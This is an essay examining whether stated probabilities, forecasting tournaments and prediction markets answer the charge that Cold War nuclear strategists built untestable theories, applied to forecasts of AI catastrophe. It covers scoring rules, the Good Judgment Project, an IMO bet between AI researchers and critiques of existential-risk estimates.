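# Do stated probabilities and forecasting track records answer the charge once made against Cold War nuclear strategists?

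## The charge against the nuclear strategists, and the tools offered as an answer

During the 1950s and 1960s a small group of American civilians, mostly economists, mathematicians and political scientists, developed a theory of how a country can deter a nuclear attack by making sure that it could strike back. They were writing about a kind of war that nobody had fought and that never came. Their critics complained that nothing could therefore show them wrong, and that the government was building its arsenal on their advice anyway.

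People who now worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe hear much the same complaint. They too reason about an event without precedent and want governments to act before it happens. Comparisons between the two technologies are common in policy circles, although the specialists who met in Washington in February 2026 to discuss them found the analogy "informative and incomplete", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). But many of those who worry about AI state probabilities, enter contests that score their forecasts, and trade on markets where a wrong forecast loses money. The strategists are not known for doing these things. Some hold that this supplies the discipline that nuclear strategy lacked, but whether it does depends on what the critics charged.

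### The civilian strategists

Much of the new theory came from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, which the US Army Air Force started with ten million dollars left over from its wartime research budget. RAND grew out of operational research, the wartime practice of having scientists study combat data and advise commanders on how to use their weapons. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* gives the example of British aircraft hunting U-boats, which set their depth charges to explode a hundred feet down on the assumption that a submarine had two minutes to dive before the attack. The physicist P. M. S. Blackett and his colleagues found from combat records that the assumption was right on average but useless in practice, because a pilot could no longer locate a submarine that had dived so deep. They recommended a setting of twenty-five feet, and the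 results were so good that captured German crews thought the British had a new explosive.

Blackett had records to start from, and he could check his conclusions against the next attacks. RAND's analysts had no such records or later attacks to use when they took up the hydrogen bomb in December 1951. Working from the physics, a team of four drew circles for blast and heat, laid them over maps, and calculated that fifty-five bombs of twenty megatons each would destroy the fifty largest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. But they had no combat record to help them judge whether anyone would drop such bombs or what the other side would do next.

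The strategists filled the gap with models and scenarios, which were imagined sequences of events that lead to a war or take place during one. Many of the models came from game theory, the mathematics of choices in which each party's best move depends on what the other does.

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the best-known RAND paper on deterrence, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) attacked the common belief that war had become nearly impossible once both sides had the bomb. He argued that the force that would be left after an attack is what deters the attacker. That force must meet six requirements: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the first blow, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get through the air defences, and destroy its targets in spite of shelters. A weapon that fails any one of these requirements does not deter an attacker, however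 many a country owns.

Herman Kahn, a RAND staff member, spent more than a decade studying the relations between weapons and strategy, and advised several government bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission. In *On Thermonuclear War* he argued that a country with good civil defence could survive a nuclear war and recover. Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had worked at RAND, treated conflict as a form of bargaining. In one of his experiments, two volunteers who were kept apart each divided $100 into two piles, and kept the money only if their divisions matched. Most chose an even split. Schelling suggested that Washington and Moscow might likewise settle, without talking, on obvious limits such as keeping nuclear weapons out of a limited war. President Kennedy's weekend reading during the Berlin crisis of July 1961 included a paper by Schelling on nuclear strategy, according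 to the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable: The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later*.

### Green's critique

Some of the criticism was moral. James Newman, a mathematician and an editor of *Scientific American*, accused Kahn of "bloodthirsty irrationality", according to *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The political scientist Philip Green made an accusation that does not depend on finding the subject repellent. He wrote in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* (*Dissent*, January 1964) that the strategists claimed the authority of a science that did not exist. He challenged the theory of deterrence at book length in *Deadly Logic* (1966).

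Green's easiest target was Kahn, whose work on civil defence rested on a 1958 RAND study. Nobody had ever observed a nuclear war, so the study had to assume the size of the attack, the number of dead, the genetic damage and the effect on the economy. Green found that Kahn's figure for deaths from a "likely" attack varied from page to page, between 2 million and 90 million, with no stated principle behind the choice. Kahn also conceded that the study had examined radioactivity, physical destruction and casualties separately and had left out how they would interact. He was confident that a country could handle each by itself but doubted that it could handle all of them together, as it would have to in a real war.

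Green had more respect for Schelling. He granted that Schelling's experiments showed how people playing games depart from formal game theory, but objected to applying the findings to the Cold War. The volunteers shared a culture, had no quarrel with each other, and played for tiny or imaginary stakes. The psychologist Morton Deutsch ran similar experiments after inducing something like real hostility, and reached the opposite conclusion about the chances of agreement. Green fairly asked why anyone should believe Schelling's experiments and not Deutsch's. More experiments of the same kind would not have answered him, since the doubt was whether any of them resembled a superpower crisis.

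Green also challenged the models' underlying assumption that the leaders of every nuclear power would, most of the time, act rationally towards the particular ends of deterrence. He wrote that no deterrence theorist had made public any evidence that such a prediction did better than tossing a coin. Green was close to asking for a track record, although he had no scoring system in mind.

His remedy was less calculation and more openness about values. He thought that how much a nuclear power would put up with in a crisis was a matter for sober scholarship and "the inspired guesswork of statesmen". Nobody could test that guesswork either, and no one in the argument had experience of fighting a nuclear war. Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Systems Analysis in the 1960s, told a sceptical Air Force officer: "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." A writer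 in The New York Review of Books dismissed many of the strategists' recommendations as "slide-rule speculation" but still thought their influence on defence thinking beneficial in many ways.

### The Soviet first strike

One scenario, whose history Michaels (2024) traces in *Politically unthinkable?*, shows how widely an untested assumption could spread. In it, Soviet missiles destroy America's land-based missiles in their silos, its bombers on the ground and its submarines in port. Moscow then threatens to destroy American cities unless Washington accepts a ceasefire at once, and Washington gives in.

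Scenarios of a surprise attack circulated from the 1950s. Wohlstetter's paper gave the idea much of its analytical form, and supporters of a larger force soon took it up. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary on his thesis, argued that deterrent strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal". Under President Nixon, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird cited the threat of a first strike to argue for Safeguard, a system of interceptors to protect missile silos. Later in the 1970s, the former official Paul Nitze and others used the same threat to argue for a new missile, the MX, and against arms control measures. Michaels ranks the surprise attack as a more important justification for the growth of the American strategic arsenal than the other major scenario of the period, a European war that escalates.

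All of this assumed that Soviet leaders might at some point choose to strike, but hardly anyone explained why they would. Wohlstetter named defeat in a peripheral war, revolt in the satellite states and fear of an American attack, any of which might make striking first "the sensible choice for them". He did not say why a government that had lost a small war would start a thermonuclear one. In 1975 the physicist Edward Teller suggested some demands the Soviets might make, such as an end to American influence outside the western hemisphere, but did not show how an attack would secure them. A secret briefing drafted for President Reagan in 1982 stated that there was no way of predicting how such an attack might happen. Schelling (1960) had noticed the same gap in writing on accidental war, where novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how a war might begin.

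Wohlstetter gave numerical odds for hardware. He put the chance that a bomber in a blast-resistant shelter would survive the attack he described at about one in a million. For war itself, he held that it makes little sense to talk about likelihood without first specifying the circumstances. This is sound, because the chance of an attack depends on what else the attacker fears. But he did not say how likely the circumstances were, so a reader could accept his whole argument and still not know whether to expect such an attack once in ten years or once in ten thousand.

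Opponents raised strong technical objections to the scenario. Land-based missiles carried less than a fifth of the American weapons that could reach the Soviet Union, and the submarines at sea would survive. The attack would kill between 2 and 20 million Americans immediately, so Soviet leaders could hardly count on the president not to retaliate. Supporters replied that Soviet civil defence would limit the losses from retaliation. But a 1977 American government study estimated that evacuating most of the urban population would take three days, and the evacuation would have given away the surprise. Michaels observes that the two sides kept answering each other on technical points and stopped discussing motive.

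Some evidence on motive came from war games that Schelling ran during the Berlin crisis. He and the White House adviser Carl Kaysen both remembered that it had been hard to keep the imaginary crisis going because the players kept calming it down. This is only weak evidence against the scenario, because the games were American, nothing was at stake, and Green's objection to the $100 experiment applies to them too.

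The attack never came, but that fits both sides' accounts. A supporter of the MX can say that American missiles prevented it, and an opponent can say that nobody was ever going to launch it. Kahn defended remote scenarios by recalling that he had asked colleagues to write a scenario for the outbreak of the First World War, and the result seemed too implausible to use. Michaels replies that anyone whose scenario departs from decades of restraint must explain what has changed. Kahn is right that history contains surprises, and Michaels is right to ask for the explanation, but a government deciding how much to spend on guarding against the danger also needs at least a rough idea of how likely it is.

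The case against the strategists thus contains three complaints, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

- No outcome ever tested the claims. Blackett could count damaged submarines, whereas a theory of nuclear war had no wars to be checked against, and peace was compatible with nearly every version of it.
- The assumptions were hidden. Kahn printed plenty of figures, but Green thought that the sheer quantity of calculation concealed how little lay beneath it. In the first-strike scenario the decisive assumption, that someone in Moscow would give the order, was often missing from the page altogether.
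- The authors paid no price for error. Green only implies this. He notes that experts earn more prestige and higher salaries than amateurs, and fears that political acceptability was deciding who counted as an expert. If that was so, a strategist could be wrong for years at no cost to his standing.

Researchers at RAND knew how to check past claims. Wohlstetter mentions that some colleagues reviewed early promises about missiles and aircraft and found large errors, nearly all of them optimistic. The estimated cost of one missile had risen from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957. He remarked that such claims are "seldom revisited". They could be revisited because they included prices and delivery dates, while claims about what Soviet leaders would do in a crisis included no date.

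### Credences, resolution and scores

Forecasters try to give claims about politics and technology something like a delivery date. They start from a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Kennedy gave a loose one when he put the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis "between one in three and even". (Whether such a number means anything for a unique event was already in dispute; the mathematician Anatol Rapoport thought it did not.)

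A credence by itself is only a more precise opinion. To check it, someone has to write a question that events can settle, and fix in advance what will count as yes and as no. When events settle the question, forecasters say it has resolved. "Will the Soviet Union become more aggressive?" can never resolve, because two people can look at the same year and disagree about the answer. A question that could have resolved is "Will the United States and the Soviet Union sign a nuclear test ban by the end of 1963?" Its author would still have had to say beforehand whether a partial ban counted, since the treaty they signed that August allowed underground tests.

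Once many questions have resolved, one can measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone predict which days will be wet.

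Scores reward both qualities at once. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, as Green's coin toss would. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published the score in 1950, so the strategists could have used it. The logarithmic score is the average logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecaster and negative for everybody else, and closer to zero is better.

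Suppose that Anna, who is cautious, and Ben, who is sure of himself, answered three questions in January 1963. The forecasts below are invented, but the outcomes are real. All logarithms are natural.

| Question | Outcome | Anna | Squared error | Logarithm | Ben | Squared error | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the US and the USSR sign a test ban, partial or full, by the end of 1963? | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | −0.36 | 95% | 0.0025 | −0.05 |
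| Will China test a nuclear weapon by the end of 1964? | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | −0.22 | 95% | 0.0025 | −0.05 |
| Will Khrushchev still lead the USSR at the end of 1964? | No | 60% | 0.36 | −0.92 | 95% | 0.9025 | −3.00 |
| Average | | | 0.16 | −0.50 | | 0.30 | −1.03 |

Ben beats Anna on the first two questions. But he is confident that Khrushchev will stay in power, and when the Soviet leadership removes Khrushchev in October 1964, that one mistake leaves Ben with a worse Brier score than the coin. Anna does better than Ben on both the Brier and logarithmic scores, but the logarithmic score penalizes extreme confidence in a wrong answer much more heavily. If Ben had given Khrushchev a 99.9% chance of staying, his Brier score would have moved only from 0.30 to 0.33, because the squared error on a single question can never exceed 1. His logarithmic score would have fallen from −1.03 to −2.34. If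 he had said 100%, it would have been minus infinity, and no later success could have raised it. The choice of score therefore matters a lot for tail risks, events with a very low probability and very large harm, where the dispute may be over whether to say one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

Under either score, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who believes 70% and states a probability q expects a squared error of 0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q². This is smallest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% raises it to 0.25. Over many questions, exaggeration therefore worsens a forecaster's score. Over three questions, luck can easily outweigh skill, so the table is not enough reason to hire Anna.

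A forecasting tournament supplies the long run. Many people give probabilities on the same questions, and the organisers score them as the questions resolve, so each entrant builds up a track record. Generalists with outstanding records on short-range questions, mostly geopolitical ones, are called superforecasters, as distinct from domain experts, who specialise in the subject of the question. Forecasters often start with a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to supply a frequency, and adjust from that frequency. There are plenty of past cases for the outbreak of an ordinary border war, but for a first thermonuclear exchange there are either none or several dozen crises that ended without one, depending on what the forecaster counts as similar.

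Prediction markets score forecasts with money. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, one dollar if a stated event occurs and nothing otherwise, so a price of 20 cents can be read as roughly a 20% chance. A trader who thinks the true chance is 35% and buys at that price expects to gain 15 cents per contract, but loses the 20 cents if the event doesn't happen.

Questions about the end of the century resolve too late to reward forecasters or teach them anything. One substitute is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute used it in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and domain experts gave probabilities for threats to humanity up to 2100, including AI.

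These tools were built for large sets of questions whose answers eventually become known, so that skill can be told apart from luck. A person can state a probability of 10% on any of these questions without giving a reason. Which of the three complaints about the strategists of the 1960s would have lost its force if they had used these tools: that no outcome tested their claims, that their assumptions stayed hidden, or that they faced no consequences for being wrong?

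## The case that stated probabilities supply what the strategists lacked

People who think forecasting answers the old charge usually make two claims at once, and the evidence for them differs. The weaker claim, about disclosure, is that stating a probability for a catastrophe lets others see how far they disagree with the forecaster and ask why. That would help with the complaint about unstated assumptions. The stronger claim, about accountability, is that once events have settled enough forecasts, scores show whose probabilities deserve trust. That would help with the other two complaints, about untested claims and the lack of any penalty for being wrong.

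A person can disclose a belief without becoming accountable for it. People could learn what Kennedy thought from the odds he gave of war over Cuba, but nobody could tell from a single crisis whether he was good at estimating such odds.

### Disclosure

Vague words for probability caused trouble during the Cold War itself. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff described the chances of the planned landing at the Bay of Pigs as "fair". General Gray, who had worked on their assessment, was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures, because he thought that people had misread the word, as Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recall in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. (The CIA's Sherman Kent had already found that colleagues who agreed on the phrase "serious possibility" meant very different odds by it.)

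Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, thinks that debates about existential risk still suffer from a lack of stated probabilities. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he argues that policymakers rely on forecasts whether or not anyone states them. Speakers at a congressional hearing on AI assume that the risk is big enough to matter, but they rarely give the probability they have in mind. Karger wants a "reference set of probabilities", so that readers can say whether their own estimates are higher or lower and explain why. His model is the surveys of professional forecasters that economists have used since the 1960s to track how inflation expectations shift.

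Stated probabilities can show disagreements that words would hide. In the XPT, domain experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. In a later project, Karger and his colleagues brought together 22 people with opposed views on AI. The worried group put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference, yet members of both groups could have signed a statement that catastrophe was unlikely but possible.

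The blogger Scott Alexander makes the same point about vocabulary in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. "Very unlikely" describes both the chance that people will reach Pluto by 2050 and the chance that they will reach the Andromeda Galaxy, but reaching Andromeda would require new physics. A speaker could invent more adverbs to mark the difference or use the hundred levels that percentages already provide.

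Alexander also answers the complaint that people quote probabilities in place of arguments. He compares citing the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 20% estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe to mentioning that climatologists believe in global warming. The listener learns that a well-informed person has found some arguments convincing, and can go and read them. This is a fair defence of quoting Bengio, but someone who hears only "20%" learns how worried he is without learning which step of his reasoning to examine. The advocates of the Soviet first-strike scenario skipped a step, Moscow's decision to attack, and they would have revealed more by putting a probability on that step than on the whole scenario.

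Stated probabilities can also make the people who read them more cautious. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) report experiments in which national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and readier to gather more information. Military planners might fear the opposite, that a precise figure would make a risky plan look scientific and so easier to approve. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers magnified their overconfidence, especially among those who were worst at estimating. Friedman and his colleagues suggest that training may correct this.

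### Probabilities for events that happen once

Some critics reject the numbers before anyone has scored them. If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the chance of drawing a white ball is 40%, and anyone can check this by drawing repeatedly. Nobody can rerun the century to see how often AI destroys humanity, so a figure for that looks invented to them.

Alexander replies that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much the speaker knows. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin biased in an unknown direction, and for an unknown process whose two results somebody has labelled "heads" and "tails" at random. A listener can ask how much evidence supports the figure.

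He goes on to say that a person who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that people find this absurd only because they do know things, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world. The second claim is persuasive. The first works for the coin because its two labels are interchangeable, but "extinction" and "no extinction" are not, and someone who instead divided the future into extinction, a lesser disaster and no disaster would start by giving extinction a one-in-three chance. Ignorance therefore doesn't determine a starting figure. The probability has to come from what people know, which includes their choice of reference class, and they disagree about that.

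Alexander's better argument is that if a number works as a probability, there is no reason to call it anything else. Suppose Samotsvety, a team of forecasters who win contests and make money on prediction markets, give a 17% chance that Congress will impeach President Biden. Their forecasts are well calibrated, and other skilled forecasters, working separately, arrive at a similar figure. The figure changes with the news by amounts that most people find reasonable. An oil trader who relies on such figures will do better over the years than one who adds five points to each. Alexander offers the word "shmrobability" to anyone who still objects, and puts his own shmrobability that AI will end humanity before 2100 at 20%.

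In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman explains why a single outcome cannot settle whether a stated probability was good. If a general claims a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses, nobody can tell whether he judged badly or had bad luck. But one can collect all the battles in which generals claimed 70% and count how many they won. Although each battle is as unrepeatable as an impeachment, the forecasts form a repeatable series, and a person's record on other forecasts can make their forecast of a unique event more credible.

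This answers the objection that no one can assign a probability to a unique event. It also means that the number's credibility depends on a track record, and before 2011 few people had tried to build such records for world politics on a large scale.

### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Research teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities on some five hundred questions about world affairs. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and graded their forecasts using the Brier score.

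One question was whether French or Swiss investigators would find polonium in the remains of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, years after his death. Tetlock (2015) says in *Edge Master Class 2015* that some people with strong views read this as asking whether Israel had killed Arafat, and answered no. The best forecasters listed the ways polonium could have got into his body, of which an Israeli assassination was only one, and gave a higher probability that it would be found. The investigators did report polonium.

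IARPA wanted the teams to beat the unweighted average of the crowd by 20% in the first year, rising to 50% in the fourth. The Good Judgment Project passed the fourth-year target in its first year and in every later one, and no other team did. Tetlock credits part of this to his project manager and thinks the rival teams suffered more from mismanagement than from a lack of expertise.

He names several things that raised accuracy. The project attracted good forecasters, who tended to be intelligent, open-minded and willing to make fine distinctions between probabilities. It put them in leaderless teams that met online, and advised them on how to disagree. It also gave them about an hour of training on common biases and on starting from comparable past cases, which improved accuracy by about 10% over the following year. By one measure, superforecasters looking 400 days ahead did about as well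 as ordinary participants looking 80 days ahead.

The remaining gain came from how the project combined forecasts, a method it called extremizing. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds a different clue that justifies moving to 70%. Each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3. Someone who had both clues would reach odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is only 70%. The project's algorithm therefore pushed the average of a large crowd away from 50%, by an amount the researchers had estimated from earlier questions. This made ordinary volunteers almost as accurate as superforecasters. It hardly helped the superforecasters, who had already shared their clues.

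The most important result for the claim about accountability is that some forecasters are consistently more accurate than others, as Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic report in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (2017). If the scores had reflected only luck, one year's best forecasters would have been ordinary the next, and a government would have gained nothing by listening to them.

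The scores also changed what forecasters had reason to say. At Tetlock's class, the political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out that an analyst who is 95% sure that Osama bin Laden is in a certain house has a reason to say 100%, because if she is right she becomes the person everyone consults. The Brier score only slightly favours honesty here. Her expected penalty is 0.0475 if she says 95% and 0.05 if she says 100%, and that difference may not outweigh a promotion. The tournament avoided the problem because its volunteers did not have such careers at stake. IARPA's rules did not let the project pay them for accuracy, so they competed for reputation.

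The volunteers' performance against professionals is less certain. The Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported, from classified sources, that the project did 25 or 30% better than a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to secret information. That figure rests on one journalist's account of data that outsiders could not examine. Tetlock also concedes that the tournament did not show that superforecasters can regularly beat large financial markets. Still, the project's researchers studied political judgment roughly as Blackett had studied depth charges. They kept records, compared methods against outcomes and found that some worked better.

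### What rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to test whether distinctions as fine as that between 60% and 65% add useful information. They rounded the numbers to match common verbal expressions of probability, including those that American intelligence analysts are supposed to use, and compared the rounded forecasts with the originals. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate.

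The Brier score helps explain why this counts as evidence. If the right probability is p and a forecaster reports q, the average penalty rises by (p − q)². On the intelligence agencies' scale, "unlikely" covers 20% to 45%. Replacing a forecast of 22% with the middle of that range, 32.5%, adds about 0.011 to the penalty if 22% was right. If forecasters could not tell a 22% event from a 32% one, the replacement would do no harm on average. Rounding did reduce accuracy, so the finer numbers must have contained information. Friedman and colleagues conclude that explicit probabilities are justifiable "even in domains as complex as world politics".

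The same formula shows that this evidence is weak for very small probabilities. Rounding 0.1% up to 1% multiplies the stated risk by ten but adds less than 0.0001 to the average Brier penalty. A difference of that size would be very hard to detect, even in a large tournament, and disputes about extinction are often over probabilities in this range.

### A disagreement about AI that resolved

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, both prominent researchers on the dangers of AI, disagree about how abruptly it will advance. In November 2021 they looked for a prediction they would disagree on, and settled on one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which school students attempt six hard problems over two days. Christiano recorded the odds in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level by the end of 2025,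 and Christiano gave 8%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025.

Yudkowsky and Christiano still had to agree on what would count. Yudkowsky had referred to the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had referred to a system built before the contest. Christiano set out his criteria shortly before the 2025 Olympiad, when traders on the play-money market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* put the chance at 45%. The system had to keep to the students' time limit of four and a half hours a day, and it would get no partial credit. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best.

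In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems within the time limit and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. The Olympiad's coordinators graded its solutions, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. OpenAI announced the same score, graded by three former medallists. The market resolved to yes, and according to a comment under the original post, Christiano confirmed the result. But neither system solved the sixth and hardest problem, so *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) describes the outcome as less than clear-cut.

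Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. An observer who had trusted them equally should therefore now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, if this forecast is all he has to go on. Christiano had called this "1 bit of epistemic credit" in advance, a bit being one doubling of the odds. Had no AI won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because 92% is barely more than 84%. Both men did badly in absolute terms. Their Brier scores on the question were about 0.71 and 0.85, where a coin would have got 0.25. (Entrants in the XPT forecast the Olympiad too.)

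The exercise worked very well as disclosure. Christiano had even written down that after a gold medal he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a sudden takeoff in AI capabilities from 30% to perhaps 50%. Few of the strategists' claims about Soviet intentions came with a comparable statement of what would change the strategist's mind.

The bet showed much less about who understands AI. Christiano had warned that it mainly tested his intuition about a field in which he had never worked. The contest was also unusual. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that AI systems could already solve problems as hard as the five they solved, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had managed before. With a more typical set of problems, the same technology might not have won the medal.

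One bit is little evidence, but ten independent results of this kind, all in Yudkowsky's favour, would take an observer from even odds to about a thousand to one. Christiano wanted a bigger portfolio of bets, but the two had trouble finding any. They had looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Under the same post, Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years before 2045 with economic growth above 10%. He admitted the bet would be awkward, because Yudkowsky could hardly win it until the world was about to end.

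### What the argument must assume about extinction

These results can lead to a trustworthy probability of extinction only if forecasters who do well on questions that resolve within a year or so also do well on questions about the end of the century, and if people who can tell 20% from 30% can also tell one in a thousand from one in a hundred. Karger does not claim that skill carries over in these ways, and says of his own tournament that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

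The method of combining forecasts also has to work for questions about extinction. If researchers extremized a crowd's 5% by squaring the odds, as in the example of the two clues, they would get about 0.3%. In the Good Judgment Project, researchers could learn from resolved questions how much to extremize. They have no resolved questions about extinction, so a seemingly technical choice could change the published risk by a factor of nearly twenty.

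Alexander's step from impeachment to extinction raises the same difficulty. People can watch his 20% estimate change with the news, as Samotsvety's 17% would. But nobody has shown that forecasters are calibrated on extinctions, the XPT's two groups of forecasters did not converge, and no trader can profit over the long run from correctly predicting human extinction. Alexander grants that people should hold probabilities about AI more tentatively than those about politics, but he thinks a number is still the clearest way to state a tentative opinion, which is an argument for disclosure.

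One of Tetlock's arguments holds even if all of these assumptions are false. The writer Nassim Taleb distrusts forecasts of rare disasters and recommends building systems that can withstand shocks instead. Tetlock agrees that extreme events are important, but replies that such protection is expensive and nobody can have a contingency plan for everything. A government that spends more on one danger than on another has already judged how probable each is, as well as how large. Stating that judgment lets others challenge it, but a minister choosing between extinction risk estimates of 1% and 6% must still weigh the reasons behind each, because no one has a track record on extinction that could show which to trust.

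## The case that numbers repeat the old fault

Some critics think stated probabilities make a forecaster's reasons harder to see. A figure such as 6% looks like a measurement, so people stop asking where it came from, and the forecaster gains the same unearned authority that Green criticized in the strategists. Critics made this argument about numbers in nuclear strategy long before anyone applied it to AI.

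### The Cold War objection

Rapoport, who wrote several books on game theory, attacked the strategists in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). Burns, in *Must Strategy and Conscience Be Disjoined?* (1965), considers the book's two more important parts to be its critique of theories of rational decision and its exposé of the pitfalls of strategic thinking.

Before they can start, game theorists often have to give each outcome a numerical value for each player, even when what a player stands to gain is loyalty or prestige. A reviewer of Rapoport's books in The New York Review of Books worried that people would forget how rough these values were once they saw the exact results. The reviewer wrote that numbers are precise "regardless of the confusion and vagueness from which they emerge".

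Rapoport's own complaint, according to the reviewer, was that before assigning any numbers, the strategists had chosen to treat the Cold War as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. The mathematics of such games also assumes that both players always find their best move and don't care what happens to each other. Rapoport preferred to study the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players can both gain by cooperating, although each is tempted to betray the other. When pairs of men played it 300 times in a row for money, more than half had settled into steady cooperation by the end. A government will prepare for the worst if it believes it is in a zero-sum game and look for a deal if it believes it is in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it can't work out which game it is in by making the payoffs more precise.

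Other critics questioned the probabilities. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) discussed calculations of how many weapons the United States needed to inflict a given level of damage. The calculations looked attractively simple but depended on dozens of variables whose effects could be assessed only within wide ranges of probability. Somebody had to choose the variables and assign the probabilities. In *Accidental War*, Goldstein and Miller questioned the strategists' assurance that they had properly accounted for the chance of accidental war. They argued that no control system can anticipate every kind of aberrant behaviour.

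Kahn defended the use of numbers, and the Hudson Institute, the research organisation he co-founded, quotes his defence in an account of his work. He agreed that people were right to be suspicious of calculations, but denied that analysis without numbers was any less misleading. He thought that even an intuition could be communicated accurately only with numbers. He admitted that they might give "an appearance of great certainty", and said he had therefore often used words such as "about" and "might".

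Alexander and Karger defend probabilities for AI on much the same ground. Kahn had a point, since his readers would have learned less from "heavy casualties" than from any figure. But adding "about" to a figure doesn't answer Green's objection that Kahn chose his figures without stating a principle.

### Past cases

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) bring a similar charge against forecasts of human extinction from AI. They object to governments relying on these forecasts, but not to researchers making them for academic purposes or companies using them. They also have no objection in principle to giving a unique event a probability, and largely agree with Alexander about that. They say that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence, and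 that people should ask for it just as readily about AI.

A forecaster can answer that request with past cases or with a theory. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The choice of reference class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Comparable cases are harder to find for political events, but Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no exact precedent in 2015, could be compared with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

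Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they think extinction from AI is far more unusual than anything on Tetlock's list. Forecasters have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. They argue that none of these cases helps to estimate whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, the main questions in dispute.

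One reply is that forecasters can do useful work without a good reference class. On Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts from volunteers, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021. It rose to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Two weeks before the invasion, Al Jazeera published an article saying it would not happen. Someone who followed the percentages was better informed than someone who weighed commentators against each other. However, this is a single success, and the forecasters knew that Russia had already seized Crimea and could watch its troops gathering. Forecasters of extinction have much less evidence to use.

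Some people say that a total nuclear war has no meaningful probability because it is unprecedented, and that its chance over the next century is therefore 50/50. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests asking them for several related probabilities. If someone says 50% for the next hundred years and also 50% for the next fifty, their answers leave no chance that the first such war will come in the second half of the century, which hardly anyone believes. So ignorance does not make every number equally good. But many sets of numbers pass this test, including very high and very low ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask what could justify choosing between them.

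### Theory

A reliable theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate how often large ones occur. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the resulting estimates because the system is purely physical.

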